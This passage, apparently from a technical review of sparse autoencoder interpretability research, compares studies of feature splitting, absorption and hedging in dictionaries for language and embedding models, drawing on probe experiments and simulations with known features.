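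Peng and colleagues found this pattern in the latents for words that begin with "a". In the 512-latent dictionary, one latent fires on at least 88% of the test words in each of four groups, those beginning with "ah", "ab", "ap" and "as". In the 2,048-latent dictionary, the closest equivalent fires on all the "ah" words but only 24% of the "ab" words, because a separate "ab" latent fires on most of those. In the largest dictionary, a general "a" latent reappears alongside the narrower ones and fires on at least 93% of each group.

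The table also shows why adding latents may not be enough to separate the features. If the intensities are fixed, two latents reconstruct every text exactly, with only one active per text. An L1 penalty also favours these merged latents, as it did with the blue square, however many latents are added. The features separate only if their intensities vary enough and the sparsity setting allows more active latents. Peng and colleagues accept that excessive sparsity can cause splitting, and they suspect that it affected Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. It may also have affected the GPT-2 dictionary that contains the Einstein latent. That dictionary was trained with an L1 penalty and uses about 42 latents per token.

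Peng and colleagues describe their molecular results as illustrative and hope that others will test the model systematically. They say that the latents of the largest dictionary are proxies that nobody has certified as atomic. In the analysis, these latents are basic by assumption, since each of the "a" latents in the largest dictionary decomposes into itself.

### Which latents are the parts?

An interpretable decomposition doesn't show which latents are the parts, because it is often possible to produce one in either direction. Suppose that nine latents stand for individual scientists, and each direction is a shared "scientist" component plus an equally long component of its own, all at right angles to one another. Each individual is then a sum that includes "scientist". But the average of the nine directions has a cosine similarity to the "scientist" direction of

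$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 1/9}} \approx 0.95$$

because the individual components largely cancel out. Someone could therefore describe "scientist" as a mixture of Einstein, Newton and seven others, and the description would be both accurate and easy to interpret.

Closeness between directions is no better a sign that one latent is part of another. Bussmann and colleagues list the Einstein latent's nearest neighbours in its own dictionary, and one of them, with a cosine similarity of 0.47, fires on references to Edison. Edison has a lot in common with Einstein but isn't part of him. To clarify the problem, the researchers borrow a distinction from the philosophy of concepts. On one view, the concept of Einstein literally contains the concept of a scientist. On another, it only supports the inference that he was one, in which case the concepts form a network with no bottom level. The researchers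 lean towards containment when they call some latents more atomic than others, but they don't commit to it.

A commenter on their post objected that a small, lossy meta-SAE might succeed even on an ideal dictionary if it could ignore rare properties. One author replied that an ideal dictionary would have no structure relating its features, so a meta-SAE would have nothing to find, but was unsure whether such a dictionary was possible or even desirable. The reply is right only if the directions of truly basic features are unrelated, and they may not be. Many of the "true features" conjectured by Bricken and colleagues would lie in tight clusters, and a meta-SAE could find shared structure there even if every feature in a cluster were a separate unit of the network.

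The inputs a latent fires on provide information that its direction doesn't. Einstein was a scientist *and* a German *and* a famous person, so the Einstein latent fires on fewer texts than a latent for any of those properties would. The "transform" latent fires on texts about mathematics *or* electrical equipment *or* the films, so it covers a wider range than the specific latents that contribute to it. Both directions are sums, but the Einstein latent behaves like a conjunction and the "transform" latent like a loose union, so the two research groups could both be right about their own examples.

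Peng and colleagues' theory also allows conjunctions, such as "pet + cat". But while Leask and colleagues expect larger dictionaries to contain more of these latents, Peng and colleagues expect them to separate, given suitable sparsity, into broad latents and a specific one. For Einstein, the specific latent would represent whatever is left after removing science, fame and Germany.

The 45% of the variance that the meta-SAE leaves unexplained may contain such remainders. Bussmann and colleagues say that Einstein is "greater than the sum of his meta-latents" and that the remainder could be unique to him or could be decomposed further. The size of the remainder depends on the size of the meta-SAE. They acknowledge that a meta-SAE as large as the original dictionary would learn the same latents. Choosing the meta-SAE's size is therefore another choice of resolution. They don't claim to have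 found the true atoms, and they would not be surprised if meta-latents were about as atomic as the latents of an ordinary dictionary of the same size.

Their analysis of the word "talk" has a related weakness. In a 24,576-latent dictionary, a single latent for "talk" has one meta-latent. In the 49,152-latent dictionary, that latent splits into seven narrower ones, most of which have additional meta-latents, such as one for verbs used as nouns. This makes the broad latent look basic. But the researchers trained that meta-SAE on eight dictionaries together, and they suspect that broad latents received their own meta-latents largely because similar latents appeared in several of the dictionaries. The meta-SAE's training data may therefore have determined which latents looked basic.

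### Causal tests and varying intensities

Bussmann and colleagues also used meta-latents to change what GPT-2 predicts about cities. When they replaced the Tokyo latent with the Paris latent, the model's preferred answers for Tokyo's country, language, continent and currency all changed to those of Paris. Editing the meta-latents instead let them change only some of these answers. They removed the meta-latents for Japan, city references and names starting with T, and added one for features of Romance languages. The model then preferred French and the euro but still placed Tokyo in Japan and Asia.

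The separation was far from clean. Before the edit, the model favoured "Japan" over "France" by roughly 300 to 1, and afterwards by less than 3 to 1. The researchers found the edit by trying every combination of the two cities' meta-latents, and for some changes no combination worked. They could also move Tokyo to France by adding the meta-latent for words ending in "-us", but found their own explanation for this unsatisfactory. They tested only a few cities and did not measure side effects on the model's other behaviour.

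The experiment shows that the network's later layers respond somewhat differently to different components of the Tokyo direction, but not that the network built the direction from those components. Any set of vectors with different effects on the output would allow some selective editing. The same test isn't possible for Peng and colleagues' molecules, because they come from an embedding model's final output, which no later layer uses.

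A more direct test is whether the intensities vary independently. If texts about Einstein differ in how strongly the network represents him as German and how strongly as a scientist, one fixed direction can't capture both, which produces the (*a* − *b*)²/2 error from the blue-square example. If the two intensities always keep the same proportion, the activations on those texts give no reason to prefer two units to one. Peng and colleagues' examples provide some evidence of independent variation. The question "are autobots stronger than decepticons?" activates the latent for the film franchise in the largest dictionary but not the general "transform" latent, and other texts do the reverse. The researchers chose these texts by hand, so they don't show how often one latent activates without the other. The Einstein decomposition has no comparable check, because a meta-SAE is trained only on the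 decoder directions, not the activations.

### Making latents harder to decompose

If decomposability were only a defect, training a dictionary to avoid it should give better units. In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) trained a dictionary of 20,480 latents on GPT-2 Large together with a meta-SAE, and penalised the dictionary when the meta-SAE could easily reconstruct its decoder directions. At the best setting, the average correlation between latents' firing fell by 7.5%, but reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. Levinson also had a language model describe each latent and then use the description to tell real examples from altered ones. The average score (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) rose from 0.230 to 0.248, but the latent trained with the penalty scored higher in only 51.6% of matched pairs.

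The strongest penalty instead raised co-occurrence by about 3%, and it increased reconstruction error by at least 13%. Levinson attributes this to an overly strong penalty forcing directions apart even when their similarity reflects something real in the data. If so, some latents can be decomposed because the properties they represent really are related.

The individual cases don't clearly favour either side. An ordinary dictionary had one latent for the word "too", while the penalised dictionary had two, one for "too" meaning "excessively" and one for "too" meaning "also". These are narrower than the original, whereas breaking up the Einstein latent gave broader latents such as "scientist". The original "too" latent scored 0.727 on the description test and its replacements scored 0.681 and 0.174, so the finer division didn't make the latents easier to describe.

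The evidence is mixed on whether compositions disappear as dictionaries grow. Peng and colleagues compared the directions of their latents for prefixes beginning with "a" and found that the median cosine similarity fell from 0.144 in the 32,768-latent dictionary to 0.008 in the largest. This drop would be expected if the latents stopped sharing a common component, though the larger dictionary also had twice as many active latents per text. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that shared structure increased with size in ordinary BatchTopK dictionaries. In the largest, a meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in decoder directions, compared with 42% for a design that nests smaller dictionaries inside a larger one.

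Each of those meta-SAEs had a quarter as many latents as the dictionary it decomposed, so it could have explained about 25% just by copying a quarter of the dictionary's latents, and the meta-SAEs grew along with the dictionaries. A fairer test would be to train meta-SAEs of a fixed size on increasingly large dictionaries, at several levels of sparsity. If Peng and colleagues are right, the share explained should fall once the dictionary is large enough and enough latents can be active, whereas it should not fall if larger dictionaries mainly produce more compositions.

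## Checking latents against labelled concepts

Comparing two dictionaries can show that they disagree, but not which is wrong. Labels provide an outside reference. If researchers already know which inputs have a property, they can check whether a latent fires on exactly those inputs, and how this changes with the dictionary's size and sparsity.

### Scoring a latent as a classifier

A latent can serve as a yes-or-no test for a property. Its precision is the share of the inputs it fires on that really have the property. Its recall is the share of the inputs with the property that it fires on. The F1 score combines the two:

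$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 is 1 only if the latent makes no mistakes, but a lower score doesn't show which kind of mistake it makes. A latent with an F1 of 0.81 might have a precision and recall of 81% each, or it might never fire wrongly but miss about a third of the cases where the concept is present.

Researchers usually compare latents with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns one direction in activation space from examples labelled for a property. It classifies an input as having the property if the activation points far enough along that direction. An autoencoder trains without labels, whereas a probe is trained to detect one particular property. The probe's accuracy therefore measures how well a single direction can pick out that property, but not whether the network uses it.

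### First letters in Gemma 2 2B

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) chose a property with undisputed labels, the first letter of a word. A language model receives "short" as a single token rather than five letters, so it has to learn the spelling. Gemma 2 2B does this well for first letters. The researchers gave it prompts with a few worked examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word. They recorded the activation at the new word, trained a probe for each of the 26 letters on 80% of the words, and tested it on the rest.

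For each letter, they then found the latent whose encoder weights were closest in direction to the probe. There was usually one clear candidate, or at most a couple. They repeated this with dictionaries from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection, using all those with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents that cover the main stream of activations running through the model's layers.

The latents' scores varied widely, and no dictionary did as well as the probes. The kind of error depended on sparsity. At a low L0, the letter latents were precise but missed many words, while at a high L0 they caught most of the right words but also fired on wrong ones. Average F1 was highest at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in the first half of the network and 50 to 100 in the second half, but the best L0 varied by letter. For a rare letter such as Z, the sparsest dictionaries did best.

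So which words a "starts with S" latent covers depends partly on a setting the researcher chose, even though a probe can find the letter at any setting. The differences between letters also complicate the theory of Peng and colleagues, in which features can be recovered at a suitable sparsity. If Z and S have different ideal sparsities, no single dictionary has the ideal sparsity for both.

### The word "short"

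A letter latent can miss a word that starts with its letter. For example, in a 16,000-latent dictionary for layer 3, with an L0 of 59, latent 6510 appears to track "starts with S" and has an F1 of 0.81. In a sample prompt with several S words, it fires on all of them except "short". The probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can spell it, so the information is present in the activation. Latent 1085 fires on "short" instead, and it responds to variants of that one word, such as "short" and "SHORT".

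Latent 1085 also encodes the first letter. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction to the reconstruction.

To find out whether the model depends on this, Chanin and colleagues ablated each active latent (set its activation to zero) and measured the change in the model's output. They took the logit of the correct letter, which is the raw score that the model turns into a probability, and subtracted the average logit of the other 25 letters. Ablating latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while ablating any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. Logits are on a logarithmic scale, so a drop of 6 cuts the odds of S against a typical other letter by a factor of about 400.

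The latent might have had this effect through some other part of its direction. To test this, the researchers removed the component along the probe from latent 1085's direction and ablated only the rest, and the effect disappeared. The removed component therefore accounts for essentially all of the latent's influence on the first letter, even though the latent's cosine with the probe is 0.12 and the component makes up only about 1.4% of the direction's squared length.

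Chanin and colleagues named this pattern feature absorption. Training for sparsity encourages it because one active latent represents what would otherwise take two. It is also easy to miss. Someone who looked only at the inputs that activate latent 6510 most strongly would conclude that it tracks words beginning with S, because those examples would not reveal the exception.

### Telling splitting from absorption

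In a 16,000-latent dictionary for layer 0, latent 7112 fires on tokens that begin with a lowercase "l", and latent 7657 fires on tokens that begin with a capital "L". Both are easy to recognise, and together they cover the letter. Chanin and colleagues don't regard this kind of splitting as a problem, since either one latent or two could be more useful depending on the purpose.

They detect splits with a *k*-sparse probe, a classifier that can use only the *k* latents most helpful for the task. They raise *k* from 1 to 15 and count a split whenever one more latent raises F1 by more than 0.03. For L, the second latent adds about 0.08 and each later one adds less than 0.01. They think any threshold between 0.01 and 0.05 would work well. By this measure, splits are more common in sparser dictionaries.

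To measure absorption, they take the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all of the letter's latents, including any split ones, are silent. They then estimate the effect of ablating each active latent on those tokens (or on a random 200 of them, if a letter has more). A token counts as a case of absorption if it meets two conditions:

- The latent whose ablation does most to lower the score for the correct letter has an effect at least 1.0 larger than that of the next latent.
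- That latent's cosine similarity with the probe is above 0.025.

The absorption rate is then

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{tokens with absorption}}{\text{tokens with the letter that the probe classifies correctly}}$$

The absorption rate rises with dictionary size and sparsity. Shi and colleagues report that the average reaches about 0.35, which means that for roughly a third of the tokens the probe gets right, the letter latents do not activate and a single other latent carries the letter. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and a smaller number that they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, using both L1 penalties and TopK.

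The rise with dictionary size counts against the simplest version of the hopeful view, in which a larger dictionary keeps the correct latents of a smaller one and adds new ones. But it doesn't show that the network lacks a fixed set of features. The probes recover the first letter better than any of the dictionaries do, which suggests that the problem is in the dictionaries.

The line between splitting and absorption is less sharp than the two measures suggest, because the test for a split depends partly on how many of the letter's tokens a latent covers. Suppose a letter latent never fires wrongly and has a recall of 70%. A second latent has to cover more than another 4% of the letter's tokens to raise F1 by 0.03, which a latent for one word can't do. If the letter latent lost a tenth of its tokens, the loss would therefore count as a split if one other latent covered them all, but as absorption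 if separate latents each covered one word.

The properties that remain still differ, because someone might want to track "begins with a lowercase L" but not "begins with S but isn't 'short'". Absorbing latents also tend to align only slightly with the probe, with a typical cosine of 0.05 to 0.15.

### How reliable the absorption rate is

The rate may be too low because it leaves out cases in which several latents share the absorbed letter, or in which the letter latent fires weakly instead of not at all. It also can't cover the last third of the network. By about layer 18, Gemma 2 2B has copied the first letter from the word's position to the position where it produces the answer, so ablating latents at the word has little effect.

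The absorption test may also count false cases. Shi and colleagues point out that Chanin and colleagues set three thresholds by hand and did not estimate the test's false positive rate. The cosine threshold of 0.025 is especially lenient. In Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional layers, a random direction would exceed it about one time in nine, but would reach 0.05, the bottom of the typical range, less than one time in a hundred. Chanin and colleagues use the cosine threshold only as a quick filter and rely on the ablation for their main evidence.

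A more serious limitation is that the researchers calculated the rate without the test that made the "short" case convincing. In that case, they removed the probe direction and the effect disappeared. For the tokens counted in the rate, they know that one latent affects the answer and points partly in the probe direction, but not that it affects the answer because it points that way.

The trends are probably more trustworthy than the exact rates. The researchers recalculated the rate for the first four layers by comparing the correct letter with the strongest other letter instead of the average of the others. The rates were slightly higher, but the curve had nearly the same shape.

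### Prefixes, cities and species

Peng and colleagues also used labels, but their results point the other way. They expected large enough dictionaries to recover broad and narrow features together, and tested this on their dictionaries for text-embedding models with three sets of nested categories:

- **Word prefixes.** They used the 200,000 most frequent English words, labelled by first letter and by first two letters.
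- **Cities.** They used 69,182 cities, labelled by continent and country.
- **Species.** They used 123,495 species, labelled at six levels from kingdom down to genus.

For each category and dictionary, about half of the data was used to choose the latent and firing threshold with the best F1, and the rest was used to calculate F1. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average F1 was highest in a dictionary of 65,536 or 131,072 latents. In Gemma 2 2B, by contrast, letter latents from the 16,000-latent dictionaries had higher F1 than those from the 65,000-latent ones.

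They also counted the pairs of parent and child categories that a dictionary recovered with two different latents, and this number also rose with dictionary size. However, they counted a category as recovered if its F1 was above 0.6. A latent with no false positives can reach 0.6 with a recall of 43%, so a parent latent could lose more than half of its cases to absorption and still pass.

The city results have a further weakness. No dictionary could reliably detect a city's continent from its name alone, so the researchers embedded one question asking what country the city is in and another asking what continent. Because they measured the country latents and the continent latents on different texts, the results don't show whether both would fire on the same text, which is what absorption would prevent.

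The word prefixes provide a better test. As the dictionaries grow, F1 for the prefix "a" falls and then recovers, reflecting the loss and return of the general "a" latent in the Gemini dictionaries. In the largest one, that latent fires on 95% of "ab" words and a separate "ab" latent fires on 75%, so the two fire together on at least 70%. With full absorption, the general latent would not fire on any word where the "ab" latent fired. Some other letters show a similar dip and recovery.

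The dip disappears when the smaller dictionaries can use 128 active latents per text, as many as the largest ones. Peng and colleagues suggest that splitting may therefore result mainly from too strict a limit on active latents. However, they ran this comparison at only five of their nine dictionary sizes. They left out the 2,048-latent dictionary, in which the general "a" latent misses most "ab" words, so a dip at that size could have gone unnoticed.

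They also looked for hierarchies without using labels, by finding pairs in which one latent usually fires when a narrower one does. The largest Gemini dictionary had 114,762 such pairs. For example, a latent for food fires with one for potatoes, which fires with one for hash browns. Broad and narrow latents can therefore coexist on a large scale, but the count doesn't measure how common absorption is, because a pair qualified only if the broad latent fired on roughly 70% or more of the narrow one's texts. If the broad latent had lost most of those texts, the pair would be left out.

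### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in several ways at once.

| | Chanin and colleagues | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Layers of a text generator, one vector per token | Final output of two embedding models, one vector per text |
| Dictionary sizes | About 16,000 and 65,000 | 512 to 131,072 |
| Active latents | Many settings at each size | Rises with size, from 32 to 128 |
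| Narrower units | Mostly single words | Two-letter prefixes, countries, lower levels of the species hierarchy |
| Effect of a larger dictionary | More absorption | Higher average F1 |

Sparsity probably explains part of the disagreement. Peng and colleagues allowed 64 active latents in their 16,384-latent dictionary and 128 in their 65,536-latent one, the two sizes that the Gemma study compared. The Gemma results suggest that this doubling alone would reduce absorption. Both studies found that broad latents perform worse when too few latents can be active.

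They disagree about how much loosening the sparsity limit helps. Chanin and colleagues concluded that adjusting size and sparsity would not be enough, because at a high L0 the letter latents begin to fire on the wrong words. The recovery of the "a" latent suggests that this problem isn't always so serious, since F1 penalizes wrong firings.

An experiment with only two dictionary sizes can detect a rise in absorption but not a later fall. Under Peng and colleagues' theory, the Gemma dictionaries could be in the middle range of sizes, where broad latents go missing, and larger dictionaries with more active latents would bring those latents back. But 65,000 latents were already enough for the embedding models to do well. For the theory to explain both results, a layer of Gemma 2 2B would have to need a larger dictionary than the output of an embedding model does.

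The kind of model may be the most important difference. A dictionary for single tokens has many latents for individual words, such as latent 1085. These have to fire on their words anyway, so each can absorb the first letter without requiring another active latent. A dictionary trained on whole questions and passages probably has fewer such latents. Later layers of a text generator also compute with the information at each token, which might affect how strongly the activation represents a word's identity compared with its spelling.

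Finally, scoring whole groups of words could hide some absorption by latents for single words. If an "a" latent fires on 95% of "ab" words, latents for particular words might have absorbed the other 5%. This can't explain the whole disagreement. Peng and colleagues give figures for four two-letter groups, and in these the "a" latent in the largest dictionary misses at most 7% of the words, far below the highest absorption rates in Gemma. But they chose the letter A as an illustration, and latents for other letters may miss more.

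A direct test would be to train dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B across the full range from 512 to 131,072 latents, with several sparsity settings at each size, and measure F1 and absorption.

### Human labels and the network's units

Shi and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the absorption rate compares latents with the directions of supervised probes, not with the model's own units. People chose the 26 letters as categories and trained the probes to fit them. Absorption is an error only if the network has a "starts with S" feature for the dictionary to find.

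The network might not have a separate feature for words that start with S. Perhaps it represents each word as a single unit that includes its spelling, and the vectors for S words happen to point partly in the same direction. A probe would still find that direction. But latent 1085, which stands for "short" together with its first letter, would then describe the network correctly, and the general latent 6510 would be misleading. Shi and colleagues make a similar point about latents that merge correlated features. If the model itself merges them, a dictionary that does the same describes the model correctly, even if its latents don't match someone's list of features.

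The ablation evidence provides a partial reply, because it shows that the model's answer depends on the direction that the human-supplied label helped to find. Chanin and colleagues experimented on words held out from the probes' training, so the probe learned its direction from other S words. Yet the component along this direction accounts for nearly all of latent 1085's effect on the model's answer for the first letter of "short". Later layers therefore seem to get the first letter from a direction that "short" shares with other S words, and not from something specific to "short".

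A second experiment supports the reply. The researchers set the latent for a word's true first letter to zero and activated the latent for a different letter at its usual strength. With the best dictionaries in layers 7 to 9, the model's prediction shifted substantially towards the new letter on average, but it changed completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption could explain some of the failures, since setting a latent to zero does nothing if it was already inactive. The edits worked better with the 16,000-latent dictionaries than with the larger ones, which have more absorption.

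The reply has limits. The experiment that removed the probe direction covers only one word in one dictionary, as Shi and colleagues note, and every prompt asked the model for a first letter. It also shows only that the network uses the direction, not that the direction is a single unit. If the network had separate features for lowercase and capital L, with overlapping directions, a probe trained on both kinds of word would find a direction between the two. Removing that direction would impair the model's answers for both, just as it would if the network had a single feature for L.

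## Simulations in which the true features are known

In a simulation, the researcher chooses a set of feature directions and how often each feature is active, then adds up the active directions to produce artificial activations. The researcher then trains an autoencoder on these activations as they would on a real network's. If its latents don't match the chosen features, the mismatch comes from the autoencoder or its settings.

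### Absorption with four features

Chanin and colleagues used a small simulation to explain why a "starts with S" latent might miss the word "short". They placed four features at right angles to one another in a space of 50 dimensions, each with an intensity of exactly 1 when active. One feature was active on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. The dictionary also had four latents and was trained with an L1 penalty.

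When the features were active independently of one another, the autoencoder recovered them exactly. Each latent had the direction of one feature and fired only on inputs where that feature was active.

The researchers then made one of the rarer features a child of the common one, so that it was still active on 5% of inputs but only when the common feature was active too. The parent latent kept the right direction but stopped firing whenever the child feature was active. The child latent fired on the right inputs, but its direction became the sum of the parent and child features' directions. The other two latents were as accurate as before. The number of latents still matched the number of features, which was four, although two of the latents no longer behaved like the features.

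As with the blue square, the cause is a lower L1 penalty. When an input has both parent and child, using one merged latent instead of two separate ones lowers the activity from 2 to about 1.41. These inputs make up 5% of the total, so the average activity per input falls from 0.40 to about 0.37. The reconstruction is perfect either way, so merging loses no accuracy. Absorption occurred even though the penalty had a weight of only 0.00003 in this experiment.

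Chanin and colleagues also proved that the loss falls all the way from the correct solution to the absorbed one. They described the route with a number δ that goes from 0 to 1. The encoder for the parent latent subtracts δ times the child's direction, and the decoder direction of the child latent gains δ times the parent's. The reconstruction stays perfect at every value of δ. In their proof the child latent's direction can grow longer, so the activity on inputs with both features falls from 2 to 1. If its length is fixed at one, the activity is

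$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41. Training moves in small steps towards a lower loss, and nothing along this route stops it.

### Varying intensities and looser hierarchies

A real network's features probably vary in intensity. When the researchers let the parent feature's intensity vary, they found what they call partial absorption, in which the parent latent fires weakly instead of not firing at all.

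In the sample inputs, the child's latent fires at about 1.27 when the child is present, which supplies the child's direction in full and about 0.78 of the parent's. If the parent's intensity is 1, the parent's latent fires at 0.22 to make up the difference. If the intensity is 0.9, it fires at 0.12. If the intensity is 0.75, it does not fire, because the child's latent already supplies slightly more than needed. With both features at full intensity, the total activity is 1.49, well below 2.

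Whether the parent latent detects the parent feature therefore depends on how strong the feature is and how weak an activation the researcher counts as detection.

Absorption also becomes less accurate if the child can be stronger than the parent. The child latent then sometimes adds more of the parent's direction than the input contains. To correct this, the parent latent would need a negative activation, which the encoder can't produce. Peng and colleagues say that allowing a child to be stronger than its parent is an important difference between their theory and Chanin and colleagues' account of absorption.

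Absorption doesn't require a strict hierarchy. In another version of the simulation, the child appeared without its parent 5% of the time. When both were present, the parent latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1, so the child latent still included about a third of the parent's direction. When the child appears alone, the reconstruction therefore wrongly includes about 0.3 of the absent parent. This error limits absorption, but it matters relatively less when the sparsity penalty is heavier.

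### More latents than features

The autoencoder recovered independent features exactly when it had four latents, one for each feature. With a fifth latent, the correct solution would no longer minimise the L1 loss. The common feature and any one of the rarer features are both active on 1.25% of inputs. A latent for that combination would reduce the total activity on those inputs from 2 to 1.41, provided the two single-feature latents stayed inactive, which an ordinary encoder can achieve. The average reduction is only 0.007 per input, but again no loss of accuracy offsets it.

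The same reasoning applies to each additional latent until there are 15, one for each combination of the four features. Each input would then need at most one active latent. Training might not find these solutions, but they have a lower loss. A larger dictionary could therefore keep producing new units, interpretable as combinations, from a system with only four uncorrelated features.

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) credit a researcher named Till with pointing out that autoencoders may invent features in this way, as in the example of three colours and three shapes.

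### Fewer latents than features

*Feature Hedging* is mainly about the opposite case, a dictionary that is too small. Chanin and colleagues found that such a dictionary often mixes the missing features into its latents, rather than representing some features correctly and leaving out the others. They call this hedging.

Their simplest simulation has two features at right angles, each with an intensity of 1, and a dictionary with a single latent. The first feature is active on 25% of inputs. The researchers varied how the second feature depends on the first.

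| Second feature | What the single latent learned | Effect of a stronger L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of the first | The first feature | None needed |
| Active only when the first is | The first feature plus some of the second | No improvement |
| More likely when the first is active | The first feature plus some of the second | Can remove the mixing if the correlation is weak |
| Less likely when the first is active | The first feature minus some of the second | No improvement |

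Even in the independent case, part of the dictionary was wrong. The decoder adds an offset to every reconstruction, and this offset contained the second feature at a strength of 0.2, the feature's average over all inputs.

Squared error is responsible for the mixing, because it rewards being partly right about two features over being exactly right about one. Suppose that the second feature is a child of the first, and that it is present on a fraction *q* of the first feature's inputs. Suppose also that the latent uses a single direction of length one for both reading and writing, tilted by an angle θ from the parent towards the child. The average squared error on the parent's inputs is

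$$(1-q)\sin^2\theta + q\,(1-\sin 2\theta)$$

and it is smallest when

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2q}{1-q}$$

The best angle is zero only if the child never occurs. In the simulation, *q* was 0.2, so the best latent contains about 0.24 parts of the child for every part of the parent. Chanin and colleagues report a ratio of about a quarter. The tilt reduces the error from 0.20 to 0.15.

The hedged latent still has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the true parent direction, so it would pass the 0.7 threshold that researchers use to match latents between dictionaries. But a latent in a small dictionary may hedge over many missing features at once, and the distortions add up.

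Hedging is worse in small dictionaries, because more features lack a latent of their own, while absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow, because it needs a latent for the child. When the two features were only correlated, a dictionary with two latents learned both correctly. But for a strict parent and child with constant intensities, no dictionary size learns both correctly under an L1 penalty. A dictionary with one latent hedges, and adding a second leads to absorption. A third would not help, because the total activity of latents of length one can never be less than the length of the vector they reconstruct, and the absorbed solution already reaches that minimum.

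So no dictionary of any size would return this pair of features, even though the pair is discrete by construction. Leask and colleagues infer from their experiments that real networks have no correct dictionary size, but that could be true even if those networks have a fixed list of features.

### Looking for hedging in language models

If part of a missing feature is mixed into a latent that has absorbed nothing, giving the missing feature its own latent should remove that part. Chanin and colleagues used this prediction to look for hedging in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. They trained a dictionary on 250 million tokens, added 64 new latents, and trained it on another 250 million. They also continued training a copy without the new latents. They measured how far the old latents' decoder directions in the extended dictionary had moved, relative to those in the copy, along the directions of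 the new latents. From this they subtracted the movement along 64 random directions.

The movement was much larger in narrow dictionaries, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer. It shrank as the dictionaries grew but was still above zero at 65,536 latents, the largest size tested. This may partly explain why Peng and colleagues found fewer persistent latents in their 512-latent dictionaries than in their 4,096-latent ones, although nobody has measured hedging in those dictionaries.

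In a separate case study, the researchers added a single latent to a dictionary of 8,192. The new latent fired on links to CSS files, which control the appearance of web pages. Among the old latents, the one that lost the largest component along the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute that such links use. Since "rel" also appears in other kinds of link, the old latent looks like a parent whose direction had included part of a child's.

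These measurements show that latents depend on which other latents are in the dictionary. They are weaker evidence that missing features explain this dependence. In k-means, adding a group centre also shifts the neighbouring centres, even if the data are spread evenly with no natural groups. The latents of an autoencoder dividing a continuous range into pieces might shift in the same way.

### Allowing too few or too many active latents

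Sparsity can cause errors even when the dictionary has the right number of latents. Chanin and colleagues tested absorption using 12 orthogonal features and a BatchTopK dictionary, which capped active latents at an average of two per input instead of applying an L1 penalty. The parent feature was active on 40% of inputs, its child on 60% of those, and each of the other ten features on 15% of all inputs. The dictionary absorbed the parent into the child's latent, as in the earlier simulation.

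Absorption occurs here because an average input contains 0.40 + 0.24 + 1.50 = 2.14 active features, slightly more than the cap allows, so a dictionary with the correct latents would have to leave something out. Absorption makes the parent latent unnecessary whenever the child is present, which lowers the average to 1.90, within the cap. With a cap of three, both solutions would reconstruct every input perfectly, and the loss would not favor absorption. The simulation shows that absorption can occur without an L1 penalty, but it also supports the suggestion by Peng and colleagues that splitting results mainly from too strict a limit.

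If the limit is too high for the size of the dictionary, the autoencoder doesn't learn the correct features, so Chanin and colleagues used 12 features in this test instead of four. As the limit rises, sparsity constrains the solution less, and many different dictionaries can produce accurate reconstructions.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), which they cite in *SynthSAEBench* (2026), that an incorrect L0 leads to incorrect features. They describe the mechanism as the same mixing of correlated features that occurs in hedging. Peng and colleagues found in their own simulations that the number of active latents has to be suitable, with some room for error. Their dictionaries also recovered many more of the true features than their theorem guarantees.

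Nobody knows how many features a real network has or how many are active at once. A researcher may therefore set both the dictionary size and the sparsity too high or too low, and either error can produce latents that look meaningful.

### A benchmark with 16,384 features

A model with four features could exaggerate problems that are minor in a realistic setting. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a much larger simulation as a standard test for autoencoders. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at once. A few features are common and most are rare. About two thirds of the features (10,880) belong to 128 trees, in which a child feature is active only when its parent is, and only one child of each parent can be active at a time. The simulation also includes weaker correlations between features.

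The researchers trained five kinds of autoencoder, each with 4,096 latents, at L0 values from 15 to 45. They deliberately used fewer latents than there were true features, because they believe this is always the case with dictionaries for language models. They then matched each latent to the true feature with the closest direction and calculated how well the latent detected that feature.

The best average F1, about 0.88, came from Matryoshka autoencoders, which nest smaller dictionaries inside a larger one. Supervised linear probes for the 4,096 most common features reached 0.974, so a method trained on the true features could avoid most of the errors. The comparison isn't exact, because the autoencoder score covers only features that were the closest match for some latent. Missed features therefore don't lower the average, and two latents can count as matches for the same feature.

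An F1 of 0.88 can also be read more hopefully, because the average latent tracked a real feature fairly well even though the dictionary had only a quarter as many latents as there were features. This is broadly what Peng and colleagues would expect if small dictionaries recover the most common features first. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable? (2026)*, which uses the same simulation, assumes that a dictionary of this size learns roughly the 4,096 most common features. It includes an artificial "oracle" dictionary whose latents are exactly those features, which gives it an F1 of 1 by construction. Training is unlikely to find this dictionary, because mixing in some of the other 12,288 features lowers the reconstruction error.

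Raising L0 increased recall and reduced precision, the same pattern of errors as in the first-letter latents in Gemma 2 2B. The pattern appears in the simulation even though every feature exists there. Its appearance in Gemma is therefore not evidence for one possible explanation, that the network has no "starts with S" feature for a latent to match.

### Good reconstruction from the wrong features

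The benchmark also tested Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which choose latents one at a time. At each step, the autoencoder selects the latent that best fits the still-unexplained part of the activation, then subtracts that latent's contribution. Of the five kinds of autoencoder tested, these reconstructed activations best, but their latents matched the true features poorly.

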